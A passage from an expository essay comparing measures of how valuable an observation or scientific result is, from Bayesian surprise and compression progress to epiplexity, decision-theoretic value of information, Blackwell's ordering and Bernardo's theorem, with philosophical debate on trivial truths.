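*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) also changes the updating rule. In its experiments, the new method can match the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) instead scores an experiment by how well it can detect that the model is wrong. This score could lead the farmer to test a moderate dose, where a curve and a straight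 line make different predictions. But using it requires some idea of how the model might fail.

### Settled beliefs and rare anomalies

An observer that has already seen a lot of data can also learn too little from a new result. In *Mutual Information Surprise* (August 2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that Bayesian surprise makes an observer "stubborn", since each new observation moves its beliefs less than the one before. Their example is Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lives unusually long for a particle of its class. They argue that one such observation would hardly change physicists' beliefs about how long these particles live, so under Bayesian surprise the discovery would count as a mere anomaly.

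The coin shows a milder version of this problem. When a tail follows ten heads, the gain is 0.55 bits. When it follows a million heads, the surprisal rises to 20 bits, but the gain is still only 0.61 bits. The observer has learned that tails are possible, which may be the most important fact about the coin, yet the gain is less than the 1 bit from learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

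The size of the information gain depends on which beliefs the measure covers. A physicist who tracks only the average lifetime of a class of particles will barely change that estimate after one exception. If the physicist also gives some probability to an unknown kind of particle, the same exception may change their beliefs a great deal, which would make the gain large. The J particle is therefore better evidence against using a narrow set of hypotheses than against information gain in general.

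Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier remedy, confidence-corrected surprise, which compares the observer's current beliefs with those of a beginner who has seen only the new observation. This stays sensitive however much evidence has accumulated, but someone has to decide what a beginner believes. Their own proposal drops beliefs about hypotheses altogether. They estimate the mutual information between a system's inputs and its outputs, which measures how well one predicts the other, and define

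mutual information surprise = estimate after n + m observations − estimate after n observations.

This is not Lindley's mutual information, which relates an outcome to an unknown quantity. A large rise in the new measure suggests that the inputs have become better predictors of the outputs. A fall suggests that learning has stalled or that the system has changed. Since estimates vary by chance, Wang and colleagues prove limits within which the difference should stay, with probability at least 1 − ρ, if the true relationship is stable:

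ln((n + m) / n) ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) ln(n + m) / (n + m), in nats.

With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the estimate can fall by about 0.37 bits or rise by about 0.89 bits before the test reports a surprise.

The measure was tested on a simple rule in which the output is the last digit of a whole-number input, starting from 100 observations. It stayed within its limits during ordinary exploration. It fell below them when the system observed the same point 100 times, and when random digits replaced the outputs. It rose above them when noise disappeared, and when a new region produced new output values. Surprisal and a version of Bayesian surprise based on changed predictions fluctuated or drifted without a clear threshold. These results are encouraging but informal, because the proof assumes far fewer new observations than old ones, and the repeated-point test added 100 to the original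 100.

In a simulation of spreading pollution, Wang and colleagues used the measure to decide how widely mobile sensors should sample and when to set old data apart. Using it reduced the average error of four sampling methods by 24% to 76%, which is good evidence that the measure helps manage a stream of data in a changing environment.

The measure is weaker as a definition of an important result. It also rose above its limits when the system sampled very widely without checking anything, which Wang and colleagues treat as a warning sign, not a discovery. It also cannot respond to a single observation, because its limits do not apply when m = 1. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can tell from one observation whether it is informative or an error. The defence is sensible, but it means the measure would miss a lone exception like the one in their own example.

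### Where information gain and compression progress agree

Both measures are zero for noise that the observer already understands, and both fade once the observer has learned everything it can from a source. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* describes Itti and Baldi's theory as converging with a theory of surprise based on algorithmic information.

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, a method that makes learning agents explore, worked out the connection. Suppose an observer uses beliefs q about θ to encode its data x. In a standard scheme, the description length is

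−log₂ p(x) + D(q ‖ p(θ | x)).

The first term does not depend on q. The second measures how far q is from the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when applied to all the data. If the observer replaces its old beliefs with those, the second term is zero, so the number of bits saved is D(old ‖ new). Information gain is D(new ‖ old), the same divergence with its arguments swapped.

The direction matters little for small changes but a great deal for large ones. When an eleventh head follows ten, the saving and the gain are both between 0.005 and 0.006 bits. Houthooft and colleagues noticed no significant difference between the two rewards in their experiments, which they attribute to the small size of each update. Ten heads seen at once, however, give a saving of 11.0 bits but a gain of 2.15 bits. If a result completely rules out a hypothesis, as a tail rules out a two-headed coin, the saving is infinite,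 because the old beliefs gave weight to a hypothesis under which the result could not be encoded.

### Where they part

The derivation assumes perfect Bayesian updating and a fixed set of hypotheses. Herrmann and Schmidhuber conclude that neither measure is a special case of the other, partly because information gain usually doesn't include the length of the model.

This can make the scores very different, as in the earlier record of 1,000 answers, 900 of them yes. Learning the bias saved about 526 bits, but the information gain from a uniform prior is about 4.7 bits. That is close to the 5 bits the two-part code used to state the bias, because information gain counts roughly those bits as the value of the result, whereas compression progress subtracts them from the bits saved.

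The same reversal appears with a single elaborate theory. An observer that gives a theory a prior probability of 2⁻³⁰ and later becomes certain of it gains 30 bits. In the code that matches this prior, the theory also takes 30 bits to state, so it produces compression progress only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than 30 bits. Information gain is therefore higher for theories that seemed unlikely, even if they explain little.

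Information gain also barely increases with the amount of data a theory covers. If the record grows to a million answers with the same proportion of yeses, the saving grows about a thousandfold, but the gain rises only to 9.7 bits. An observer therefore gains little by collecting more records of one thing, but a law such as Newton's also gets little credit for how much it explains.

Information gain has a practical advantage over compression progress, since an observer can estimate the expected gain before running an experiment. But the estimate takes a lot of computing. With the basic simulation method Rainforth and colleagues describe, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as much.

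Information gain also depends on what the observer treats as unknown. If θ is a coin's bias, 1,000 tosses provide about 4.4 bits on average. If θ is the outcome of the next toss, no number of earlier tosses can provide more than 0.28 bits on average, because the outcome remains uncertain even when the bias is known exactly. If θ is the record itself, reading 1,000 fair tosses provides 1,000 bits, although the record cannot be compressed. Information gain therefore excludes noise only if the noise is not part of what the observer is trying to learn.

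*Optimal experimental design* illustrates the same choice with one sensor that measures a substance drifting through a square area. The best position for the sensor is a short distance from the centre if the goal is to find the substance's source, but the same formula gives a quite different position if the goal is to predict the later concentration at a particular place.

Compression progress also depends on a choice of this kind, because a compressor can find only certain regularities. As Schmidhuber points out, an observer that predicts each digit of pi only from the few before it will do no better than guessing. If it later finds the short program that prints the digits, the whole saving counts as compression progress, even if the observer had never considered that program. Bayes' rule, by contrast, cannot add a new hypothesis, because any hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays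 at zero.

Information gain also has trouble with mathematical proofs. In the standard theory, an observer that is certain of some axioms is also certain of everything that follows from them, so a proof cannot change its beliefs and every theorem scores zero. A proof can have value only if the observer is uncertain about the consequences of what it already believes. Compression progress avoids this problem because it assumes an observer that can find a shorter description of old data just by computing for longer.

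## Value as structure: measures that set randomness aside

Kolmogorov complexity cannot rank strings by how interesting they are, because noise scores highest and a row of zeros scores lowest, and neither is interesting. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to fix this by separating a string's structure from its randomness and measuring only the structure.

Three strings of a million digits each show how the measures behave: all zeros, a record of fair coin tosses, and the binary digits of pi.

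### Sophistication, logical depth and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication in the late 1980s, building on an idea of Andrey Kolmogorov's. It is the length of the model in a two-part code that is nearly as short as possible. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a program p as the model and a string d as the data. The program has to print x when it receives d, and the two lengths together may exceed K(x) by at most c bits, an allowance known as the slack:

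soph_c(x) = the smallest |p| for which p prints x from some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c.

The program p must also stop on every input. Without this condition, p could be an interpreter and d the program it runs. The same short interpreter would work for every string, so every string would have low sophistication.

For the zeros, p can be a program that prints as many zeros as d specifies. For the coin tosses, p can copy d, because no description of the tosses is much shorter than the tosses. For pi, p can be a program that calculates the digits. All three programs are short, so sophistication is low in every case.

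In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM researcher Bennett measures a program's running time instead of its length. In its simplest form, the logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. Bennett reasons that a very short program is the most plausible explanation of a string, so its running time is how long the string plausibly took to produce. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because a program that contains the string and copies it out is fast, and no other program is much shorter. The digits of pi may be deep, since no known program is both as short as the simplest ones and as fast as copying, but nobody has proved that they are.

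Some strings are certainly deep. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a list that records whether each program shorter than n digits ever stops. The list has almost 2ⁿ entries, but it can be rebuilt from the number of programs that stop, which takes only about n digits to write. A computer runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The time this takes grows faster than any computable function of n.

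The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define the effective complexity of a thing as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made this precise. They treat a theory as a probability distribution E over strings, with two costs: K(E), the length of the program that computes it, and H(E), its entropy. A good theory of x has to meet two conditions:

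- K(E) + H(E) exceeds K(x) by no more than a chosen slack.
- x is typical of E, meaning that its probability is not much lower than 2^−H(E).

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among its good theories. For the earlier record of 1,000 answers, a good theory is a source that gives "yes" 90% of the time. Beyond a short fixed program, the bias takes about 5 bits to state, and the other 469 bits are entropy. For the million coin tosses, the theory is a fair coin plus the length of the record, which takes about 20 bits to state.

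| String of a million digits | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | Low | Low | Low |
| Binary digits of pi | Low | Low | Low | Possibly high |

All three measures remove the coin tosses from the top of the ranking, but only logical depth could separate pi from a row of zeros. Sophistication and effective complexity are almost the same quantity. Antunes and colleagues report that they agree to within an amount that grows as the logarithm of the string's length, provided the slack can vary by a similar amount. They prove that depth agrees with both in the same sense, after the busy beaver function converts running time into program length, which is an extremely coarse conversion. (On the complexity-runtime profiles of Herrmann and Schmidhuber, a deep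 string is one whose curve keeps dropping at very long running times.)

### Depth without importance

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett describes a "slow growth law", which he proved for depth. Under this law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. Copying hardly changes depth either, so a flask full of bacteria is barely deeper than the single bacterium that started the culture.

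But worthless things can be deep. Outside a conference hotel, Bennett found the pull-tab of a beer can, which he called "trivial and worthless". He argued that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer, because such an object could plausibly arise only through a long evolution. Asked by a listener how the can top compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett said the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much".

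Shallow objects can also contain a lot of useful information. The digits of Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a randomly typed program eventually stops, encode the answers in the halting list far more compactly than the list does. Those answers would settle many open problems in mathematics, but extracting them takes so long that Omega is algorithmically random and therefore shallow.

### What the exact definitions leave out

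Nobody can compute any of these scores in general, because each refers to the shortest program for a string. Bennett notes that enough computation can prove that a deep string is deep, but nobody can prove that a shallow string is shallow. High sophistication is even harder to prove. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a given system of axioms cannot prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length, but no one can point to an example.

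A small change in the slack can also change the scores abruptly. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for any large enough slack c, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the slack rises by a fixed multiple of log c. Such a string with a million digits would lose at least 750,000 bits of sophistication from a comparatively tiny increase in slack. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the slack, not a single number.

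A proof by Ay and colleagues points to a more serious problem. Suppose a near-shortest program for a string has k digits and prints the string within f(k) steps, where f is some simple but fast-growing function. The string then belongs to the set of all strings that programs of up to k digits print within f(k) steps. Describing this set takes few bits, because it only requires stating k and f. The set has fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ members, so singling out one of them takes about k bits, the length of the string's own program. The set therefore counts as a good theory of the string, although it captures nothing particular to that string.

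Since f can be as large as a tower of n powers of n, this catch-all theory covers any string that a near-shortest program can print in an imaginable amount of time. That presumably includes every genome, novel and weather record. Under a mild technical condition, the effective complexity of such strings is little more than the logarithm of their length, so in practice the exact definition assigns almost no structure to anything people will study.

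Gell-Mann and Lloyd's approach has a possible way out, because it lets someone restrict which theories count. Ay and colleagues illustrate this with the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. A scientist who "judges" this value to be important accepts only theories that explain it, and so tends to find a higher effective complexity in the universe than a colleague who treats it as an accident. If the two scientists know the same things and differ only in what they care about, this version of the measure is not purpose-free. (A restriction can also come from knowledge, such as the measured temperature of a gas, and then this objection does not apply.)

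Ay and colleagues' theorem also holds for a wide class of such restrictions, each of which raises the limit only by about the length of its description. So unless a string is astronomically deep, a high score must come mainly from the list of features somebody considered important.

### Epiplexity: structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the assumption of unlimited computing time. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though its weights take up megabytes. An observer with unlimited time could regenerate the network, but for anyone else it contains a lot worth learning.

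They therefore limit the observer to T computing steps. Let X be a source of data, such as a process that generates whole datasets, and let P be a program that models it. Within the time limit, P has to be able to generate samples and also to calculate the probability of any given sample. P* is the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over what the source may produce. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the source (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the average length of the remaining data is its time-bounded entropy. Minimum description length chooses a model for given data, whereas epiplexity compares sources of data for a given computing budget.

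Requiring P to calculate probabilities appears to rule out the catch-all theory, because calculating the chance that a random short program prints a given string would mean running an enormous number of programs. Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit alone would give every string trivial sophistication, since an interpreter with a time limit always stops.

A source of zeros and a fair coin both have low epiplexity, but the zeros have low entropy and the coin has maximal entropy. A pseudorandom generator scores like the coin for any observer that has limited time and lacks the seed.

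Existing proofs guarantee very little epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They call this a "very modest amount", and it is far below what they measure in natural data, so the evidence for large values is experimental.

### Reading structure from a training curve

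Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. They count the bits needed to reproduce a network's training, because counting the bits needed to store its weights directly would overstate its information content.

Their simpler estimate uses the loss, which is the network's surprisal at each new piece of data. For each piece, they subtract the loss of the finished network from the loss when the network first met it:

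epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss at first sight − loss of the finished network).

On a graph of the training run, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Random data produce no area because the loss never falls, and very simple data produce little because the loss falls at once. A long, slow decline produces a large area. For the record of 1,000 answers, the area is the roughly 5 bits that the poor early predictions added.

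The time limit covers both training and use. A network with N adjustable numbers needs about 6N operations for each token (a small unit of data, such as a piece of a word) it learns from and 2N for each token it later encodes. The researchers vary the network's size and the amount of training within the time limit to make the total description as short as possible.

This estimate is not a strict bound, and the program it implies might not run within the time limit. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on data generated by a "teacher" network and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step, but it takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the bit counts.

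### Experiments with simple rules and chess games

Finzi and colleagues first tested the measure on cellular automata, the family of row-updating systems that includes Rule 110. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained networks on datasets of 100 million tokens to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
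|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The three rules are about equally short and take the same computing time. On these examples, the ranking fits the common intuition that interesting cases lie between order and noise.

For rule 54, epiplexity also depended on how much computing the observer could use. With small and medium amounts, the best networks predicted the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks learned which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. With more computing, the networks learned more and epiplexity rose. Beyond a threshold, the best networks instead worked through the intermediate rows one at a time, and both epiplexity and the total description length fell sharply, probably because the network had found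 the simple rule. This would be a success in terms of compression progress, even though it is a loss of structure as measured by epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues consider the case unusual and expect more computing to reveal more structure in natural data.

A model may need more structure than the process that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to reason from the clues to the murderer. They tested the idea with random sequences of eight symbols. They gave a network all, some, or none of the probabilities that govern which symbol follows which, and it had to infer any missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when only some were missing, because the network then needed two methods instead of one.

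The order of the data also affects epiplexity. The researchers trained networks on games from the chess website Lichess. One version of the data gave the moves and then the final position, which the moves determine. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer the moves that led to it. With enough computing, the reversed version had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, although both contained the same games. After further training, the two networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained on the reversed data was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that the extra structure was useful for at least one task beyond the original one.

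### Predicting which data are useful

On this view, data with high epiplexity should make good training material, because a model can apply what it learns from the data to other tasks. Finzi and colleagues use this to explain why training on text improves many different abilities while training on images usually improves fewer. With the same amount of computing, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. Language also ranked first when the researchers extrapolated from published training curves to a trillion tokens. Encoding the images in larger units raised their epiplexity considerably, so the ranking depends partly on how the data is prepared.

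Finzi and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment by Jiang and colleagues on choosing training data for language models. Jiang's method favours the parts of a dataset on which the loss is currently falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way on 125 billion tokens, did better on seven tasks than one trained with ordinary sampling, and it was better at predicting text from two other collections. Finzi and colleagues found that the selected data also had higher epiplexity.

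These results support the prediction but do not show that epiplexity is the cause. Text and images differ in many other ways, and Jiang's method targets almost the same quantity that the simpler estimate measures. A stronger test would be to choose datasets by epiplexity in advance and then compare them on tasks not used to develop the measure.

The score also changes with what the observer knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply. The code would help less if the risk model had no time to run it.

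### Structure compared with savings

Measuring structure corrects one fault of compression progress, which rewards an observer for keeping more records of the same thing. When the record of yes-or-no answers grows from a thousand to a million, its structural part grows only from about 5 bits to about 10. Structure grows faster in richer data. Finzi and colleagues calculate that if the loss on a dataset of D tokens falls as D^(−β), epiplexity eventually grows as D^(1 − β). For β = 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. Measuring structure can therefore distinguish a source that keeps yielding new regularities from one that repeats a single fact.

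The correction undervalues the best scientific laws, because they are short. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' motions with a system of circles moving on circles, which takes more bits to state than Newton's law of gravity. Replacing the circles with Newton's law shortens the description of the observations, but it also reduces the structure in the model, so Newton's law would score lower on a measure of structure alone.

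These definitions also score data, while a result is what people find in data. One could score a result by how much it reduces what an observer has left to learn. But under the exact definition of epiplexity, receiving a result can shorten the total description by at most about the result's own length, since the best program could already have contained it. The definition does not count the effort of finding that program, and much of a discovery's value may lie in that effort. The estimates from training curves include some of it, but only for one kind of learner.

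The amount of structure also doesn't determine whether the structure matters. The grammar of an invented language could contain as many bits as a model of the immune system. Finzi and colleagues accept this, saying that epiplexity measures structure "irrespective of its content" and does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

Bennett's notion of a "wise" object comes closer to capturing importance. An object is wise if it is deep and gives quick access to many other deep objects, as the halting list does. A theorem that shortens the route to many others would be valuable in a similar way. However, Bennett requires the family of other objects to be "large and interesting", so his definition depends on a prior judgment of what is interesting.

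## Trivial facts and the choices through which purposes return

The grammar of an invented language can hold as many bits as a model of the immune system. Philosophers have raised a similar problem for anyone who values truth for its own sake. Ernest Sosa says that a random cubic foot of the Sahara would supply any number of truths "than which few can be of less interest", such as how many millimetres one grain lies from another. In *The Measure of Knowledge*, Treanor (2013) says that examples like this helped turn many philosophers away from the idea that inquiry aims at truth.

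Information gain rewards such facts, as it did the count of leaves on a tree. A cubic foot of desert sand holds at least a hundred million grains, so an observer that located each one to within a thousandth of the space would gain about a billion bits. Compression progress gives such a map a score near zero, but it can give a trivial regularity a high one. If an observer discovers that a telephone directory of 100,000 names is in alphabetical order, it no longer has to encode the order, which saves about 1.5 million bits.

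Sosa (2026) argues in *La epistemología* that truth has no worth of its own, and that many truths are worthless unless somebody is curious about them or has another reason to want them. The answer to a trivial quiz question is still trivial even if it wins a contestant a fortune. Certainty doesn't add worth either. Someone who keeps checking that they are still thinking is right every time, and as certain as anyone can be, but gains nothing of value.

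Sosa nevertheless keeps truth as the standard for judging beliefs. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Normativity*, explains that Sosa compares inquiry with activities such as whist or shooting. Someone who finds guns abhorrent can still tell a good shot from a bad one. Information gain could similarly be used only to measure how well an experiment answered its question, whether or not the question deserved an answer. That measure is enough for a scientist who already has a question, but a machine that has to choose its own questions also needs a way to judge which ones deserve an answer.

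Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks that significance depends on the questions people have. People may ask a question for practical reasons or just because it fascinates them. When it just fascinates them, Kitcher says, the aim is "simply to answer the questions that matter to us" (quoted in Grimm, 2008, *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*). On this view, bits can measure progress on a question only once somebody cares about it. Kitcher's significance is not purpose-free, because it can change with people's interests even if their knowledge stays the same.

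Grimm finds this too vague and looks for a kind of question that interests people for purely intellectual reasons. He proposes questions of the form "Why this rather than that?", such as why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. Nobody is similarly interested in how many motes of dust are on a desk. He separates this purely intellectual interest from curiosity that serves practical needs. For example, academics follow news of who is moving to which university, but he suspects they would soon tire of the same kind of news from a planet of Alpha Centauri.

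Grimm's proposal is attractive for a purpose-free definition because it refers only to what an observer thinks could have been otherwise, but the form of the question excludes very little. Grimm quotes William Alston's remark that one can ask for an explanation of almost anything, including why something happened where it did. "Why is this grain here rather than a millimetre to the left?" has the right form but is no more interesting than the distances between grains.

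### How much truth a sentence contains

Treanor thinks the objection from trivial truths rests on a mistake about quantity. Its supporters assume that if inquiry aimed at truth, it would aim equally at every truth. Treanor compares inquiry to gold mining. Every piece of gold is equally gold, but miners prefer nuggets to dust and large veins to nuggets. A vein has more gold in it, so this preference doesn't show that miners want something other than gold.

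Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, compares a fact about the distance between two grains of sand with the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Each takes one sentence to state, but the two sentences need not contain the same amount of truth. He compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the swig, except that swigs vary much less in size. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, also defends truth as a fundamental value without accepting that people should value all truths equally.

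Measuring information in bits avoids one fault of counting sentences, because splitting a fact into ten sentences adds no bits. But this measure does not produce the ranking Treanor wants. An observer that becomes certain of a statement to which it had given probability p gains exactly log₂(1/p) bits, however many of its other beliefs change as a result. An astronomer who gave the account of star formation a probability of one half therefore gains 1 bit on learning that it is true. Measuring the distance between two grains to one part in a thousand gives about 10 bits.

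Treanor proposes that a person knows more when their picture of the world is more similar to the world. He imagines Jones learning a vast number of facts of the form "no apple has ever had its centre of gravity at this point", while Smith learns everything in an encyclopedia about apples. Smith knows far more about apples, even though Jones has learned more facts. The proposal fits most people's judgment, but nobody can yet calculate how similar a person's picture is to the world. Treanor accepts that similarity is poorly understood, and that he needs to answer well-known arguments against any objective measure of it.

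### Bits compared with decisions

Learning whether a heap of sand has an even number of grains resolves 1 bit of uncertainty and, for almost everyone, changes nothing. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance that a pipe is about to burst, which would cause 10,000 in damage. Replacing the pipe costs 200, which is more than the average loss of 100, so the owner leaves it alone. A perfectly reliable inspection would let the owner replace the pipe only if it is faulty, at an average cost of 2. The inspection is therefore worth 98, although it resolves only about 0.08 bits.

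| What someone learns | Uncertainty resolved | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the heap has an even number of grains | 1 bit | 0 |
| Whether the pipe is faulty, if a burst costs less than 200 | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| Whether the pipe is faulty, if a burst costs 10,000 | 0.08 bits | 98 |
| Whether the pipe is faulty, if a burst costs 20,000 or more | 0.08 bits | 198 |

Scoring the actual result helps a little, because discovering a faulty pipe, which had a prior probability of 1%, gives 6.6 bits. But any other fact with the same prior probability gives the same score.

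The engineer Ronald Howard developed this way of pricing information in 1966. He argued that no theory based on probabilities alone, without the consequences of the outcomes, could describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker. Let u(a, θ) be the decision-maker's utility from action a when the unknown is θ. The value of an observation y is then

value = Σ p(y) maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | y] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)].

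The first term is the average result of choosing the best action after seeing y, and the second is the result of choosing without it. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free information never has a negative value on average. The decision-maker can always ignore the observation and take the action it would have taken anyway, so the first term is at least as large as the second. The two are equal whenever that action remains best after every possible observation. (The proof covers a single decision-maker, since in a contest with others it can hurt to be known to have information.)

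Expected information gain is zero much less often than the value of information, which can be an advantage. Suppose a safe has a two-digit code, and entering a wrong code costs a fifth of what the safe contains. Someone who knows one digit has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the other, which is too low to justify the risk. Either digit alone is worth nothing, but the pair is worth the contents of the safe. The information gain from each digit, however, is 3.3 bits. A result in basic science may be like the first digit, and someone who valued it only by the decisions it improves today would discard it.

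### Experiments that are better for everyone

The statistician David Blackwell found a way to rank some experiments without choosing a user. In work published in the early 1950s, he called one experiment more informative than another if someone could simulate the second by adding noise to the first. Let experiment A give outcome y with probability p(y | θ). Experiment B is a noisy version of A if there are probabilities m(z | y), which do not depend on θ, such that

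p(z | θ) = Σ m(z | y) p(y | θ).

A thermometer that shows tenths of a degree is more informative in this sense than the same thermometer rounded to whole degrees. Blackwell proved that A is more informative than B exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and goals, would do at least as well with A. One half of the proof is simple, because anyone with A can add the noise themselves and then act as they would have with B. The harder half shows that if B is not a noisy version of A, at least one decision-maker would do better with B.

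This ordering is purpose-free and relevant to every user, but it leaves most pairs unranked. Suppose a patient has an even chance of being ill. Test A always detects the illness but gives a positive result for half of healthy people. Test B never gives a false positive but misses half of those who are ill. Each gives 0.31 bits on average. If treatment costs 1 and untreated illness costs 10, test A is worth 0.25, because a negative result makes treatment unnecessary, while test B is worth nothing, because treatment is best whatever the result. If treatment costs 9, the values are reversed.

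Expected information gain never contradicts Blackwell's ordering, since adding noise cannot increase the expected gain. It also ranks the pairs that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked, but only by assuming something about what the information is for. Blackwell's ordering does not resolve the objection from trivial truths. It cannot rank a pipe inspection against a count of sand grains, because nobody can simulate either one by adding noise to the other.

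### Bernardo's theorem

Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) identified a user for whom bits are the right measure. He observed that scientists usually have no clear idea of the utility of their results. He then showed that designing an experiment to maximise expected information is a special case of maximising utility, although it looks like an alternative.

The scientist in his theorem has only one task, which is to report a probability distribution q over the possible values of θ. The utility of the report is a score that depends on q and the true value. The score has to satisfy three conditions:

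- The scientist expects the best score by reporting its actual beliefs.
- The score depends only on the probability that the report gave to the true value, not on how it divided the rest.
- The score changes smoothly as the reported probabilities change.

Apart from the two-valued case, where the second condition excludes nothing, the only scores that satisfy all three have the form

u(q, θ) = A log q(θ) + B(θ), with A > 0.

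Before the experiment, an honest report has an expected score of Σ p(θ) [A log p(θ) + B(θ)]. After outcome y, p(θ | y) replaces p(θ). When we average the new expected score over the possible outcomes and subtract the old one, the B terms cancel, because the beliefs after the experiment average out to the beliefs before it. The difference is A times the expected information gain.

Scoring a forecast only by the probability it gave to the true value is reasonable when the values are names, such as those of suspects in a crime, but less so when they are quantities. Two forecasters might give the same small probability to the place where a ship sinks, while one puts most of the remaining probability a kilometre away and the other a thousand kilometres away. Both get the same logarithmic score, although the first forecast is more useful to a rescue crew.

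Other tasks lead to other measures. *Changes in Utility as Information* derives Shannon's measure from the logarithmic score, and a different measure from a score of 1 for naming the correct value and 0 otherwise. Under the second score, the expected reward is the probability of the most likely value. Suppose a prize is in one of sixteen boxes. Learning which half of the boxes contains it gives 1 bit and raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/16 to 2/16. Opening any two boxes gives only 0.67 bits on average but raises the chance to 3/16. Someone who has to name the box should therefore prefer to open two boxes, even though this gives fewer bits.

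Information gain arguably has a purpose, the narrow one of scoring well on reports. The defence is that reporting beliefs is useful for almost any other purpose, because readers can combine the report with their own goals. A commentary on the theorem, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, presents this as a compelling reason to use information gain when a scientist cannot say in advance what the results will be worth.

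For yes-or-no questions, we can check how neutral the measure is. Suppose people face the same kind of choice as the owner of the pipe, where each stands to lose 1 and a remedy costs a fraction c of that. If the harm has probability p, a perfect test is worth min(c, p) − cp to such a person. (For the owner of the pipe, c is 0.02 and p is 0.01, so the test is worth 0.0098, or 98 on a loss of 10,000.) Adding up this value over all c between 0 and 1, with weights 1/(c(1 − c)), gives exactly the entropy of the question in nats. The weights are largest for people whose remedy costs almost nothing or almost as much as the harm.

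Equal weights give p(1 − p)/2 instead, which corresponds to the quadratic score that forecasters often use. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a wide class of scores that reward honest forecasts are mixtures of simple decisions in this way. The choice of mixture matters, since inspecting the pipe counts for 8% as much as learning the parity of the heap under the logarithmic score, but 4% under the quadratic one.

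Information gain is purpose-free in that changing an observer's goals does not change the score. But it is not neutral between purposes, because it gives the right total for one particular population of users with equal stakes. It is a sensible default when nobody knows who the users will be, but when they are known, asking them about their purposes is better.

### Languages that make a theory short

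Compression progress depends on the language an observer uses to write its descriptions. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but that constant can be large. For example, we could define a language in which the digit 0 prints the complete works of Shakespeare, and the digit 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The works then have a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of everything else rises by one bit.

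The usual reply is that the constant matters less as data accumulate. Suppose a theory takes 10,000 more bits to state than its rival because the language happens to suit the rival, but saves 0.01 more bits per observation. It catches up after a million observations and is ahead from then on. This reply works if someone chooses the language before seeing the data. In the Shakespeare example, the translator has to contain the works themselves, so the constant is as large as the new language's apparent saving.

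This reply doesn't help when the result is a single theorem or a new theory with little evidence. Nobody has found a neutral language either. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by giving less weight to computers that are hard for other computers to imitate. He proved that the weights never settle into a stable distribution, and suggested that any other attempt would fail too.

Practical languages also reflect their users' purposes. A scientific programming language includes a Fourier transform because engineers wanted one, so a theory that uses Fourier transforms is short in that language. A theory built on operations that nobody has needed is longer, even if the two would be equally long when written out in full.

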